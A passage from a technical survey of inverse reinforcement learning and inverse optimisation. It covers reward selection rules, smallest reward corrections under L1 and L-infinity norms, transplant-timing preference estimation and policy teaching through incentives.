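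The minimum gap protects against errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose there is a reward whose absolute entries sum to 1 and whose gaps are all at least ρ. Suppose also that estimating the transitions changes each coefficient of R in the gaps by at most ε, with ε < ρ. Under the estimated transitions, that reward still has gaps of at least ρ − ε, so dividing it by ρ − ε satisfies the constraints. The program's answer therefore has an L1 norm of at most 1/(ρ − ε). Its gaps under the true transitions are at least

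1 − ε/(ρ − ε),

which is not negative if ε ≤ ρ/2. Komanduru and Honorio turn this into a sample size that grows like d² log(nk)/ρ², for n states, k actions and at most d possible successors of any state-action pair. With that many samples, the recovered reward makes the expert optimal in the true MDP with high probability.

They compared the methods on 30 random MDPs with 5 states and 5 actions, and 30 more with 7 of each. Their program succeeded almost every time once it had slightly more samples than the theory requires. Ng and Russell's program succeeded far less often, as did three other methods tried on the larger problems. A likely reason is that Ng and Russell's constraints allow ties, which a small estimation error can turn into violations. But the test favoured the new program. It checked only whether the expert was optimal under the true transitions, which the minimum gap is meant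 to ensure, and it used a discount factor of 0.1, which gives future rewards very little weight.

Kim and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for several demonstrators, with a positive penalty on every state-action pair that none of them visits. They then choose one of the remaining rewards by maximising the difference between the demonstrators' return and that of a baseline policy.

### The centre of the cone

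Inverse optimisation has rules based on the shape of the cone. Scroccaro and colleagues propose the incenter, which is the axis of the widest circular cone that fits inside the original cone. They contrast it with the circumcenter, from 2023 work by Besbes and colleagues, which is the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains the original.

If the set has full dimension, finding the incenter is a convex problem. For an MDP it reads

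minimise ‖r‖ subject to r·(d_E − d) ≥ ‖d_E − d‖ for every d in Φ,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The expert must beat every other policy by at least the distance between their occupancy measures. Scroccaro and colleagues note that with a different distance, and with some violations allowed, this becomes maximum margin planning, a 2006 method by Ratliff and colleagues.

There are infinitely many constraints, but those for neighbouring vertices imply the rest. Any direction from d_E into Φ is a nonnegative combination of the directions to its neighbours, and by the triangle inequality a combined step is no longer than the separate steps added together. A deterministic expert who visits every state therefore gives |S|(|A|−1) constraints. The running example has two. The expert's occupancy measure is √6/4 ≈ 0.61 from that of the policy that always stays, and √14/4 ≈ 0.94 from that of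 the policy that always switches. The solution is approximately

r = (−0.67, 0.12, 0.99, −0.44),

and both constraints hold with equality. Always switching must lose more than always staying because its occupancy measure is farther away.

Adding a shaping vector to a reward doesn't change any constraint, so among rewards that differ only by shaping, minimising the length picks the one perpendicular to every shaping vector. Constant vectors are shaping vectors, so the entries of the chosen reward sum to zero. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its angles with other vectors. However, the incenter depends on giving every state-action pair equal weight in the Euclidean length, and nothing in the expert's behaviour supports that choice.

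Computing the circumcenter requires finding the feasible vector at the largest angle from a candidate. Scroccaro and colleagues prove that this is as hard as maximising a quadratic function over a polytope, which is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely. The problem is hard because the farthest vectors lie along the cone's edges, and a cone described by inequalities can have exponentially many edges. The incenter is easier to compute because it depends only on the distance to each wall of the cone, and each wall comes from one inequality.

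The circumcenter also has a simpler problem in an MDP, since it is not unique. Every reward is at least 90 degrees from some shaping vector or its negative, and the largest angle between any vector d_E − d and the feasible set is exactly 90 degrees, so every such vector is a circumcenter. Removing the shaping directions restores a single answer. It also removes the computational difficulty when the expert is deterministic and visits every state, because the remaining cone then has only one edge for each unused action. In the running example, the remaining cone is a wedge in a plane, and its incenter and circumcenter are the same.

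The circumcenter limits the damage if an adversary chooses the true objective from the feasible set, and the incenter tolerates the largest errors in the data that define the set's boundaries. Scroccaro and colleagues think data errors are often the more practical concern, and they point to experiments in which the incenter did better.

### The average feasible reward

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, ask which policy to use in a new setting when many rewards fit the expert's behaviour. They sort existing methods by how they handle risk. Best-case methods pick any feasible reward and act as if it were the right one. Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss, which can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss over a distribution of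 feasible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli class margin rules such as Ng and Russell's separately, as heuristics justified mainly for imitating the expert.

An average-case method amounts to choosing a single reward, the mean (or centroid) of the feasible rewards. The return r·d is linear in r, so a policy's average return over the feasible rewards equals its return under their mean. The best policy on average is therefore the one that is optimal for the mean.

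The answer depends on the distribution. A uniform distribution over the whole cone doesn't exist because the cone is unbounded. Bayesian IRL has often used a uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1 instead, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can favour some policies over others before any data arrive. In the running example, if the four rewards are independent and uniform on that range, always staying is optimal with probability 5/36, or about 14%, while each of the other three deterministic policies is optimal with probability 31/108, or about 29%.

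Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by bounding the optimal values and advantages instead of the rewards. They adjust the bound on values for each policy so that every deterministic policy's feasible region has the same volume. If the expert visits every state, each feasible reward is M^T v − λ, where v contains the values and λ contains the penalties on actions the expert doesn't take. The values range symmetrically around zero, so they average to zero. Each penalty ranges evenly between zero and the same upper limit, so all penalties have the same average. The centroid is therefore zero for the expert's actions and the same negative number for all others. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant turns this into 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for the rest.

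In the running example the centroid is (0, 1, 1, 0), which, up to a constant, only records the expert's actions. For an entropy-regularised expert who visits every state, the centroid is log π, the myopic reward. An analyst can compute either centroid from the expert's policy without knowing the transition probabilities. If a deterministic expert never visits some state, Lazzati and Metelli's estimate gives every action there a reward of 1/|A|, because the expert might have chosen any of them.

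If the range of v were not centred on zero, the centroid would change only by a shaping term. Using the same limit for every penalty matters more, because it amounts to assuming that all unused actions are equally bad on average. Doubling the limit for one action would double its penalty and could change the ranking of policies below the expert.

### Four answers for the running example

| Rule | Reward | Expert | Always stay | Always switch | Stay in A, switch in B |
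|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, state rewards, κ < 2 | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Ng and Russell, state-action rewards, 1 < κ < 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Incenter | (−0.67, 0.12, 0.99, −0.44) | 0.77 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.61 |
| Centroid | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The last four columns give normalised returns, r·d. In every row, the expert's policy is the only optimal one, so all four rewards are equally good for imitating the expert in this MDP. The first and last rewards differ only by a multiple of the shaping vector for A. Both set λ1 = λ2 = 1, and every policy's return differs between them by exactly 0.5.

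The other two rewards are not shaped versions of these. λ2 is about 1.5 times λ1 for the incenter and three times λ1 for (0, 0, 1, 0). Under both rewards, always staying is better than always switching, while the two policies tie under the rewards in the first and last rows. Under other feasible rewards, such as (0, 2, 1, 0), always switching is better. An optimal expert never has to choose between these two policies, so we can't infer from its behaviour which it would prefer.

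## The smallest reward correction under the L1 and L-infinity norms

An analyst may already have a rough reward r0, perhaps from an earlier study or a designer's first draft. A prior reward can rank policies that the expert's behaviour leaves unranked, but the expert may not be optimal under it. The analyst can then move to the closest reward that fits:

minimise ‖r − r0‖ subject to r in N(d_E).

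The change r − r0 is a reward correction, and we call its smallest possible size the correction cost. The target d_E can be behaviour the analyst has observed or wants to bring about. The L1 norm measures the size of a correction as the sum of the absolute changes to all entries, and the L-infinity norm measures it as the largest absolute change. Chan and colleagues state this minimization problem for MDPs under a general family of norms and note that L1 and L-infinity lead to linear programs. Buchheim and Duer (2025), in *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs*, date both linear programs to 1996. Ahuja and Orlin credit Zhang and Liu with the L1 version from that year, but present their own L-infinity results as new.

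### Removing the absolute values

The conditions for a cost vector to be inverse feasible are already linear, so only the absolute values in the objective keep the problem from being a linear program. Ahuja and Orlin write the change in each cost as a difference of two nonnegative variables, c'_j − c_j = α_j − β_j, where c is the given cost vector and c' is the new one. For the L1 norm, they minimise the sum of all α_j + β_j. An optimal solution never has both α_j and β_j positive, since lowering both by the same amount would reduce the sum without changing the difference. At the optimum, α_j + β_j therefore equals |c'_j − c_j|. For the L-infinity norm, they add a variable θ, require α_j + β_j ≤ θ for every j, and minimise θ.

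Most of these variables then drop out. For fixed values of the constraints' dual variables, the reduced cost of x_j is its given cost c_j minus the value that one unit of x_j contributes to the constraints. If x_j is strictly between its bounds, its new reduced cost must be zero, so c_j has to change by the full amount of the old one. If x_j is at its lower bound, c_j has to change only if the reduced cost is negative, and if x_j is at its upper bound, only if it is positive. This leaves a search over the dual variables alone, which is how Ahuja and Orlin (1998) present the problem in *Inverse Optimization, Part I*.

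### The correction in an MDP

In an MDP, the prices correspond to the entries of v, and the reduced costs are advantages with the sign reversed. Let

adv(s,a) = r0(s,a) + γ E[v(s')] − v(s)

be the advantage under the prior reward, relative to a vector v that we are free to choose. Call a pair "used" if d_E(s,a) > 0. Then

L1 cost = min over v of [ Σ_used |adv(s,a)| + Σ_unused max(adv(s,a), 0) ],

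and the L-infinity cost is the minimum over v of the largest of these same terms. For a used pair, we have to remove an advantage of either sign. For an unused pair, a negative advantage means that the action is already worse than what the expert does, so it costs nothing.

Once we have the best v, the corrected reward is

- r(s,a) = r0(s,a) − adv(s,a) for every used pair, and for every unused pair with a positive advantage,
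- r(s,a) = r0(s,a) for every other pair.

The rule is the same for both norms, but the best v is generally different.

Setting v to the expert's own values under r0 gives a simple feasible correction. The used pairs then have advantage zero, so we only lower the rewards of actions with positive advantage. This correction can be larger than necessary. Under the prior (0, 4, 1, 0), the expert of the running example does worse than a policy that always switches. The expert's values are (5, 2), and the only positive advantage is 1/2, for "B switch". Lowering that reward by 1/2 makes the expert optimal. The L1 solution instead raises the reward for "B stay" by 1/3, with v = (16/3, 8/3). This smaller change is enough because an expert in B collects the increase at every later step.

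### Gain per unit of changed behaviour

The duals of the two programs explain what determines the cost. Take any feasible reward r and any d in Φ. The expert is optimal under r, so r·(d − d_E) ≤ 0, and therefore

r0·(d − d_E) ≤ (r0 − r)·(d − d_E) ≤ ‖r − r0‖_1 × ‖d − d_E‖_∞.

The last step holds because a sum of products is at most the sum of the absolute values of one set of factors times the largest absolute value of the other. It also holds with the two norms exchanged. Dividing by the norm of d − d_E gives a lower bound on the norm of every correction.

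Linear programming duality makes the best such bound exact. The dual of the L1 program has one variable Δ(s,a) for each pair:

maximise r0·Δ subject to M Δ = 0, Δ ≥ 0 on unused pairs, and |Δ(s,a)| ≤ 1 for every pair.

For the L-infinity program, the last condition becomes Σ |Δ(s,a)| ≤ 1. The first two conditions mean that we can move some distance from d_E in the direction Δ without leaving Φ, so Δ is a multiple of d − d_E for some occupancy measure d. Hence, if the expert is not already optimal under r0,

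L1 cost = max over d in Φ of r0·(d − d_E) / ‖d − d_E‖_∞,

L-infinity cost = max over d in Φ of r0·(d − d_E) / ‖d − d_E‖_1,

where d ranges over occupancy measures other than d_E. If the expert is already optimal, both costs are zero. Heuberger, in *Inverse Combinatorial Optimization*, reports a theorem by Sokkalingam that extends this to any norm, with the matching dual norm in the denominator.

The numerator is what the expert would gain under r0 by behaving differently, and the denominator is how much the behaviour would change. The size of the smallest correction is therefore the largest gain per unit of changed behaviour. If we measure the correction in the L-infinity norm, the denominator is the sum of the absolute shifts in occupancy over all state-action pairs, and if we measure it in the L1 norm, the denominator is the largest absolute shift in any one pair.

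This measure of suboptimality differs from the gap in return. Under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), the earlier expert, which stays or switches with equal probability in A and always stays in B, has a return only 1/12 below the best possible. But moving to the policy that always leaves A changes the occupancies by (−1/6, 1/12, 1/12, 0), so the gain per unit is 1/2 for the L1 cost and 1/4 for the L-infinity cost. The feasible set depends only on which actions the expert uses, so a single mistaken action in the record can require a large correction. If the expert stayed in A only once in a thousand visits, both correction costs would be unchanged, even though the gap in return would almost vanish.

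Ahuja and Orlin suggest that the size of the correction is still a natural performance measure when people know the objective only approximately. They call a solution ε-optimal if changing each cost by at most ε per cent can make it optimal. They also relate the correction to stability analysis, which measures how far an objective can move in any direction before an optimal solution stops being optimal. In an MDP, this distance is the smallest value of r0·(d_E − d) / ‖d − d_E‖. Under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), the deterministic expert stays optimal as long as no entry changes by more than 1/4.

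Adding a shaping vector to r0 does not change the correction. Because M Δ = 0, r0·Δ stays the same, and the corrected reward shifts by the same vector. The L1 penalty in Ng and Russell's program is not invariant to shaping.

### A worked example

Suppose the prior reward is r0 = (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 1 for staying in A and 0 otherwise, and the expert switches in A and stays in B. The expert's return is then zero. The other three deterministic policies compare with the expert as follows.

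| Policy | Gain under r0 | Largest shift | Total shift | Gain / largest shift | Gain / total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, stay in B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Stay in A, switch in B | 3/4 | 3/4 | 2 | 1 | 3/8 |
| Switch in A, switch in B | 0 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 0 | 0 |

The table gives lower bounds of 1 for the L1 cost and 1/2 for the L-infinity cost. To see that corrections of this size exist, write out the advantages:

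- A stay (unused): 1 − v(A)/2
- A switch (used): v(B)/2 − v(A)
- B stay (used): −v(B)/2
- B switch (unused): v(A)/2 − v(B)

With v = (0, 0), only "A stay" has a nonzero advantage, which is 1, so the correction has L1 norm 1. The rule lowers that reward by 1 and returns (0, 0, 0, 0). This solution is unique. The expert's optimality requires r(A stay) ≤ [r(A switch) + r(B stay)]/2, which r0 violates by 1. Lowering r(A stay) by one unit reduces the violation by one unit, while raising either reward on the right by one unit reduces it by only half a unit.

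With v = (1, 1), the advantages are 1/2, −1/2, −1/2 and −1/2. The last belongs to an unused pair and needs no correction. The correction has L-infinity norm 1/2, and the rule gives the corrected reward (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0). Changing three rewards at once helps here because extra changes don't increase the norm as long as none exceeds the largest. The reward for "B switch" can be anything from −1/2 to 1/2 without affecting the norm or the expert's optimality. At 1/2, the corrected reward is constant.

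A prior reward therefore does not prevent uninformative answers. The analyst's prior reward favored staying in A, and the smallest correction that made the expert's policy optimal removed that preference.

The policy with the highest return under r0 need not determine the size of the smallest correction. That policy stays in A and switches in B, but the policy that always stays determines the size of the smallest L-infinity correction, because it gains two-thirds as much return with half the change in behaviour.

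### Ties and margins

If the expert is not already optimal under r0, a smallest correction puts the reward on the boundary of the cone. If the corrected reward were in the interior, we could move it slightly back towards r0, keep the expert optimal and make the correction smaller. For a deterministic expert who visits every state, being on the boundary means that some unused action has advantage zero, so another policy is also optimal. The dual identifies such a policy. If d attains the maximum gain per unit of change, every inequality in the derivation of the bound is an equality, so d and d_E have the same return under the corrected reward. Ahuja and Orlin find the same for routes through a network, where the smallest change makes the target route tie with the old one for shortest.

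Ties matter most when the analyst wants to influence someone, because an indifferent agent may not choose the target. Buchheim and Duer distinguish an optimistic version of the inverse problem, which requires at least one optimal solution to be in the target set, from a pessimistic version, which requires all of them to be. They note that work on inverse optimisation usually takes the optimistic version. They also prove that the optimal solutions are exactly those on a given face of the feasible region if and only if some dual solution has strict slack wherever complementary slackness allows it. For a deterministic expert who visits every state, this means that every unused action must have a strictly negative advantage.

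Requiring the expert to be the only optimum gives strict inequalities, which have no smallest solution. In the example, the L1 norm of such a correction must exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to it. The usual remedy is to require every unused action to be worse than the expert's by at least a margin m > 0. In both programs, max(adv, 0) then becomes max(adv + m, 0) for unused state-action pairs, and the rule lowers their rewards by that amount.

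With m = 0.3, the two conditions in the running example are

r(A stay) ≤ [r(A switch) + r(B stay)]/2 − 0.3

r(B switch) ≤ 1.5 r(B stay) − 0.5 r(A switch) − 0.3.

The L1 solution is (−0.2, 0, 0.2, 0), and the correction has an L1 norm of 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Lowering the rewards of both unused actions far enough would require a total change of 1.3 + 0.3 = 1.6. Raising "B stay" by 0.2 is better because it fully satisfies the second condition and contributes 0.1 to the first. Each additional unit of margin adds 4/3 to the L1 norm of the correction.

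The L-infinity norm of the smallest correction rises to 0.65, and one solution is (0.35, 0.65, 0.65, 0). The reward for "B switch" can still vary, but only between −0.65 and 0.35, so a constant reward is no longer possible.

*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) instead sets the margin on returns, requiring the target policy's return to exceed those of competing policies by at least ε. The difference matters for states that the agent rarely visits. With an action margin of 0.3, a policy that deviates from the expert only in a state with 1% of its occupancy may have a return as little as 0.003 below the expert's. A return margin of 0.15 would require a gap of 15 between the actions in that state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also uses a minimum difference ε, in a linear program for finding a reward that ranks a list of policies in a given order. Without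 ε, the zero reward would be a solution.

### Choosing a norm and weights

The L1 norm concentrates the correction on few entries, which suits an analyst who thinks that the prior is mostly right. Its objective is piecewise linear in the |S| entries of v, so it reaches its minimum at a corner where at least |S| advantages are zero, and the rule does not change those rewards. In the MDP with 20 states and 4 actions, there is always an L1 solution that keeps at least 20 of the 80 rewards. This solution also keeps the reward of every unused action with a negative advantage. The L-infinity norm spreads the correction, which suits an analyst who thinks that every entry may be slightly wrong. It often has many solutions, because it may be possible to adjust any entry whose change is below the maximum without increasing that maximum.

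For problems such as finding a minimum spanning tree, Heuberger gives a uniform L-infinity solution that shifts every element's weight by the size θ of the smallest correction, in favour of the target's elements and against all others. This fails in MDPs because a different policy can use one of the expert's actions more often than the expert does, whereas a different tree can only keep or drop each of the target's elements. For the prior (0, 4, 1, 0), the smallest correction has L-infinity norm 1/6 and lowers "A switch" by 1/6, although the expert uses that action. Raising it by 1/6 instead would leave the expert suboptimal.

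Ahuja and Orlin multiply each absolute change by a weight w_j that reflects the analyst's confidence in that entry. This replaces the limit |Δ_j| ≤ 1 in the L1 dual with |Δ_j| ≤ w_j. In the worked example, if the other entries have weight 1, the zero reward is the only L1 solution as long as "A stay" has a weight below 2. At a weight of 2, lowering "A stay" by 1 adds as much to the weighted L1 distance as raising "B stay" by 2, so both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 0) are optimal. Above 2, every solution leaves the reward for "A stay" unchanged and raises the rewards for the expert's own actions.

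Heuberger also allows different weights for increases and decreases. Suppose that raising the reward of a used pair has weight d_E(s,a) per unit, which is the return the expert would gain from it, and that every other change has weight 1 per unit. The bounds in the dual then become Δ(s,a) ≥ −d_E(s,a) on used pairs and Δ(s,a) ≤ 1 on all pairs. These hold exactly when d_E + Δ is an occupancy measure, so the smallest weighted correction equals the suboptimality gap. In the example, (1, 3/2, 1/2, 0) is a solution. Its weighted correction is 1/4 × 3/2 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/4, which is the expert's suboptimality gap under r0.

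### Network shortcuts

A general solver can handle either program, but Ahuja and Orlin also give faster methods for networks. These methods also apply to deterministic, undiscounted MDPs in which an agent travels to a goal and each step has a cost. Each action is an arc between two states. If there is one starting state and no loop has a negative total cost, planning is the shortest-path problem. Without discounting, an arc's occupancy is the number of times the agent uses it, which is 1 on the agent's route and 0 elsewhere.

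For the L1 norm with equal weights, this 0-1 structure makes the dual of the inverse problem identical to the original problem. The dual keeps each variable within one unit of its target value, which for a target of 0 or 1 is the original range from 0 to 1. The analyst can therefore solve one shortest-path problem under the given costs, then lower the cost of each arc that is on the target route but not on the shortest one by that arc's reduced cost. These reductions add up to the difference in length between the two routes. If the target route has two steps that cost 3 each, and the shortest has two other steps that cost 2 each, the L1 norm of the correction is 2.

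The L-infinity problem reduces to finding a minimum mean cycle, the cycle with the lowest average arc cost. The cycle runs forward along a competing route and back along the target route, with the costs of the reversed arcs subtracted. In the example, its total is 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 = −2 over four arcs, so the smallest correction has an L-infinity norm of 1/2. This is the gain from switching routes divided by the number of arcs whose use changes. The method still works with several starting states, where some arcs carry more than one unit of flow, but the L1 problem then needs a minimum-cost flow calculation with unit capacities instead of a shortest-path calculation.

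Neither shortcut works with discounting, where occupancies are no longer 0 or 1. By Post and Ye's bounds, if a deterministic MDP starts in each of n states with equal probability, an action that a policy uses on the way to a loop has an occupancy between (1−γ)/n and 1−γ, and an action in a loop has an occupancy between 1/n and 1. In the running example, the expert's occupancies are 1/4 for the action leading to the loop and 3/4 for the action in it. The L1 dual is then no longer the planning problem. In the worked example, one of the dual's solutions is Δ = (1, −1/2, −1/2, 0), but d_E + Δ has a negative entry, so it is not the occupancy of any policy.

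Cycles alone also can no longer describe every change in behaviour. *An Accelerated Newton–Dinkelbach Method* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2020) treats a deterministic discounted MDP as a network in which each arc multiplies the flow by a gain factor of at most 1. A loop absorbs flow if the product of its factors is below 1 and generates flow if the product is above 1. Reversing an arc turns its factor γ into 1/γ. When the expert in the running example changes to always staying, the reversed loop "B stay" generates flow, which runs back along "A switch" to the loop "A stay", where it is absorbed. This one changed action shifts the occupancies by (1/2, −1/4, −1/4, 0), which no single cycle can do. The factors cancel and leave an ordinary cycle only when two routes between the same states have the same number of steps.

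Each column of M still has at most two nonzero entries, so the L1 dual is a minimum-cost generalised flow problem, which is minimum-cost flow with gain factors. In *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) complete the proof, announced in 2024, that an algorithm can solve this problem in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on the size of the network, not on the magnitudes of the costs or gain factors. For the L-infinity norm, if we fix θ, each constraint involves at most two entries of v. In 1983, Nimrod Megiddo found a test for whether such a system has a solution, and its number of arithmetic steps also depends only on the size of the system. The analyst can therefore search for the smallest θ for which the constraints can be satisfied.

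Random transitions remove this structure too. An action that may lead to several states has a column with more than two nonzero entries, so using it sends flow to all of those states in fixed proportions. Expected visits can then be fractions even without discounting. Inverse problems can also lose structure in other ways. In *Tropical Fermat–Weber Problems over Non-Finite Data and their Inverse Formulations* (2026), the original location problem has a totally unimodular constraint matrix, but the inverse problem does not. Total unimodularity ensures that the vertices have whole-number coordinates when the constraints' right-hand sides are whole numbers.

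An analyst with a good planner can avoid writing out the full linear program. Heuberger describes a method that starts by comparing the target with only a few competitors. We find the smallest correction that makes the target at least as good as these, plan under the corrected reward, and add the resulting policy to the list if it beats the target. With r0 = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the L1 norm, the first competitor is the policy that stays in A and switches in B. Raising the reward for "B stay" by 1 is one of the smallest corrections that make the target match it, but under the resulting reward, (1, 0, 1, 0), always staying returns 1 and the target only 3/4. Once we add that policy, the corrected reward is zero everywhere, so no policy can beat the target and the search stops. The method needs no description of the MDP beyond what the planner uses, but the analyst may have to run the planner many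 times.

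## Reward correction in medical decisions and policy teaching

The smallest-correction program takes a prior reward and a policy, and finds the nearest reward under which that policy is optimal. In medicine, the policy is what a patient did, and the corrected reward is an estimate of what the patient wanted. This estimate can be wrong even if it reproduces the behaviour perfectly. In policy teaching, the policy is what a designer would like an agent to do, and the designer offers the agent the corrected reward, which only has to lead the agent to follow that policy.

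### A patient who accepted a transplant early

A patient with a willing living donor can choose when to have a liver transplant. *The Optimal Timing of Living-Donor Liver Transplantation* (Alagoz, Maillart and colleagues, 2004) models this choice as an MDP whose state is the patient's health. In each period the patient either waits or accepts the transplant. Waiting earns that period's reward and leads to a random next state of health. Accepting earns a single reward for life after the transplant and ends the process.

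Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, used the inverse problem to estimate how patients value these outcomes. The usual unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in poor health as less than a year in full health. Researchers can ask patients for their valuations, but the questions are abstract. Erkin considers this a significant drawback in *Eliciting Patient Preferences and Placing Expedited Organs* (2012). Erkin and colleagues started instead from expected life days, unadjusted for quality. They measured health by the MELD score, which is higher for sicker patients, and took the life days, the course of the disease and the decisions from clinical data. They then looked for constrained changes to the life days that would make the observed decision optimal.

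Their numerical example is a patient who accepted a transplant earlier than the unadjusted model advised. To their surprise, the correction changed only the pre-transplant rewards. The corrected values were strictly below the unadjusted life days and varied with the patient's health. Erkin and colleagues suggest that the lower rewards reflect the quality of life at each MELD score, a preference for ending the decision problem sooner, or both.

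### What the lower rewards could mean

The two-state MDP can represent a small version of this problem if A is waiting, B is life after the transplant, "switch" in A means accepting, and "switch" is removed from B. Suppose the prior reward is 0.8 for each period of waiting, 0 for the period of the operation and 1 for each period afterwards. Waiting forever is worth 1.6 and accepting is worth 1, so waiting is optimal under this prior. Accepting is optimal only if the reward for waiting is at most half the sum of the other two rewards, and the prior reward for waiting exceeds that limit by 0.3.

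| Reward | Waiting | Operation | After transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest L1 correction | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest L-infinity correction | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| Smallest correction in either norm if no reward may rise | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the reward after the transplant may change | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 |

The L1 norm reproduces the pattern that Erkin and colleagues found. Both norms reproduce it if rewards can only fall, a natural restriction here because a quality-adjusted day cannot count for more than a full day. Lowering the post-transplant reward would make accepting less attractive, so the correction has to come entirely from lowering the reward for waiting. With several states of health, lowering the post-transplant reward in a sicker state would also discourage waiting, but the effect is limited by the patient's chance of reaching that state. An analyst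 who used the L1 norm or this restriction should therefore expect much the same pattern from most patients who accept early, whatever their reasons.

The four corrected rewards in the table also differ only by shaping, and the equivalence extends to models with many states of health. Suppose a correction lowers the reward for waiting in state s by c(s). Let η(s) be the expected discounted total of these reductions for a patient who starts in s and always waits, and let η be zero after the transplant or death. Adding the shaping reward M^T η restores every reward for waiting to its prior value and raises the reward for accepting in state s by η(s). We therefore cannot tell from any choice within this model whether life before the transplant is worth less than in the prior or the transplant is worth more.

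We can't distinguish poor quality of life from impatience using the decision alone either, since both lower the reward for waiting. Evidence from another situation might help. Poor quality of life would also affect a patient with the same MELD score and no donor, and would be a reason to treat the symptoms, but a wish to get the decision over with would not carry over to that patient.

The error may also lie outside the reward. Batun, Schaefer and Roberts (2010), in *Optimal Liver Acceptance Policies for Risk-Sensitive Patients*, kept life expectancy as the benchmark and asked what attitude to risk would make each decision optimal. They studied 468 patients who received a living-donor transplant between 2001 and 2008. Only 61 chose the time that maximised life expectancy. Risk aversion could explain another 157 decisions, but the remaining 250 would be optimal only if the patients were risk-seeking.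 Batun and colleagues conclude that risk preferences cannot fully explain the timing of the transplants.

The transition probabilities are also uncertain, partly because some critical health states may be rare in the historical data, as Kaufman, Schaefer and Roberts (2017) point out in *Living-Donor Liver Transplantation Timing Under Ambiguous Health State Transition Probabilities*. A patient who planned for the worst plausible probabilities would value waiting less and might accept a transplant sooner. Because the correction program holds the probabilities fixed, it would account for this caution by changing the reward.

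### Paying an agent to change its policy

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, define policy teaching as providing incentives that induce an agent to behave in a desired way. In one of their examples, a teacher gives a student gold stars for solving problems correctly. The agent plans with its own reward plus the incentive Δ. The designer's incentives cannot be negative and must fit within a limited budget.

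Their companion paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), gives a linear program for a single target policy. It uses Ng and Russell's condition with a small margin, so that the agent strictly prefers the target. The objective is the expected payment to an agent who follows the target, or Δ·d_E in normalised form. Unlike a norm, which counts every entry of Δ, this objective counts only payments for what the target policy does.

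If payments can depend on actions, and we ignore the margin, the smallest expected payment equals the target policy's suboptimality gap under the agent's own reward, like the weighted correction in the previous section. The designer can't pay less, because the agent could keep its old optimal policy and earn at least as much as before. To achieve this minimum, the designer computes the agent's optimal values and pays the negative of the advantage for each action the target policy takes.

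Zhang and Parkes mostly attach payments to states, which can cost more than paying for actions. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 in A and 0 in B whatever it does. Paying 1/2 for each of the target policy's actions costs 1/2 in expectation. With payments on states, the designer has to make B as attractive as A by paying 1 for every visit to B, which costs 3/4. State payments also cannot induce some policies, and Zhang and Parkes give the example of staying in both states.

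Any informative reward from the feasible set may be enough to imitate an expert, but an incentive has to be large enough for the agent's actual reward. Zhang and Parkes give a five-dollar discount on a car as an example of an incentive that is too small. When the designer doesn't know the agent's reward, they propose guessing one that fits the observed behaviour and offering incentives that would induce the target policy if the guess were right. If the agent doesn't adopt that policy, its response gives new inequalities that rule out the guess, and the designer tries again. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which this process converges in a logarithmic number of rounds.

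These responses give information about the scale of the agent's reward, which ordinary observation does not. Suppose the agent's reward is (c, 0, 0, 0) with c unknown and positive. Without incentives, it behaves the same way for every c. If the designer offers 1 for each of the target's actions, the agent adopts the target if c is below 1 and rejects it if c is above 1. The designer can stop as soon as the agent adopts the target, even if the guess about its reward is still wrong.

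The problem becomes harder if the designer has no particular target and wants the most valuable policy the budget allows. Zhang and Parkes prove that this is NP-hard by encoding the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In their encoding, the agent decides whether to carry each item, the incentive has to compensate for the item's weight, and the budget is the weight limit.

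### Bounds on the size of a correction

In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues allow the designer to lower rewards as well as raise them, and measure the correction by a norm. The target policy's return must exceed that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε. They prove that it is enough to check the policies that differ from the target in one state.

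This problem always has a solution, because the designer can lower the rewards of all actions the target policy doesn't use until that policy has a higher return than any other. Changing the transitions instead doesn't always work. For example, if the reward is constant, every policy has the same return whatever the transitions are.

To bound the smallest correction, Rakhsha and colleagues define a number for each unused action a in state s:

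χ(s,a) = max(0, adv(s,a) + ε/μ(s)).

Here adv is the advantage under the prior, relative to the target's own values, and μ(s) is how often the neighbour that takes a in s visits that state. For the target's own actions, χ is zero. When the agent maximises its average reward per step, the smallest correction satisfies

(α/2) × ‖χ‖_∞ ≤ ‖r − r0‖ ≤ ‖χ‖,

where the norm can be L1, L-infinity or any of the norms between them.

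The upper bound comes from a correction that preserves the target policy's values. It leaves the rewards for the target's actions unchanged and lowers every other reward by χ(s,a).

The lower bound depends on the target's largest initial disadvantage and on α, which measures how much the next-state distributions of different state-action pairs overlap. If α is close to 1, actions hardly affect the future, so a small change in reward can't accumulate much. If there is no overlap, α is 0 and the lower bound is uninformative.

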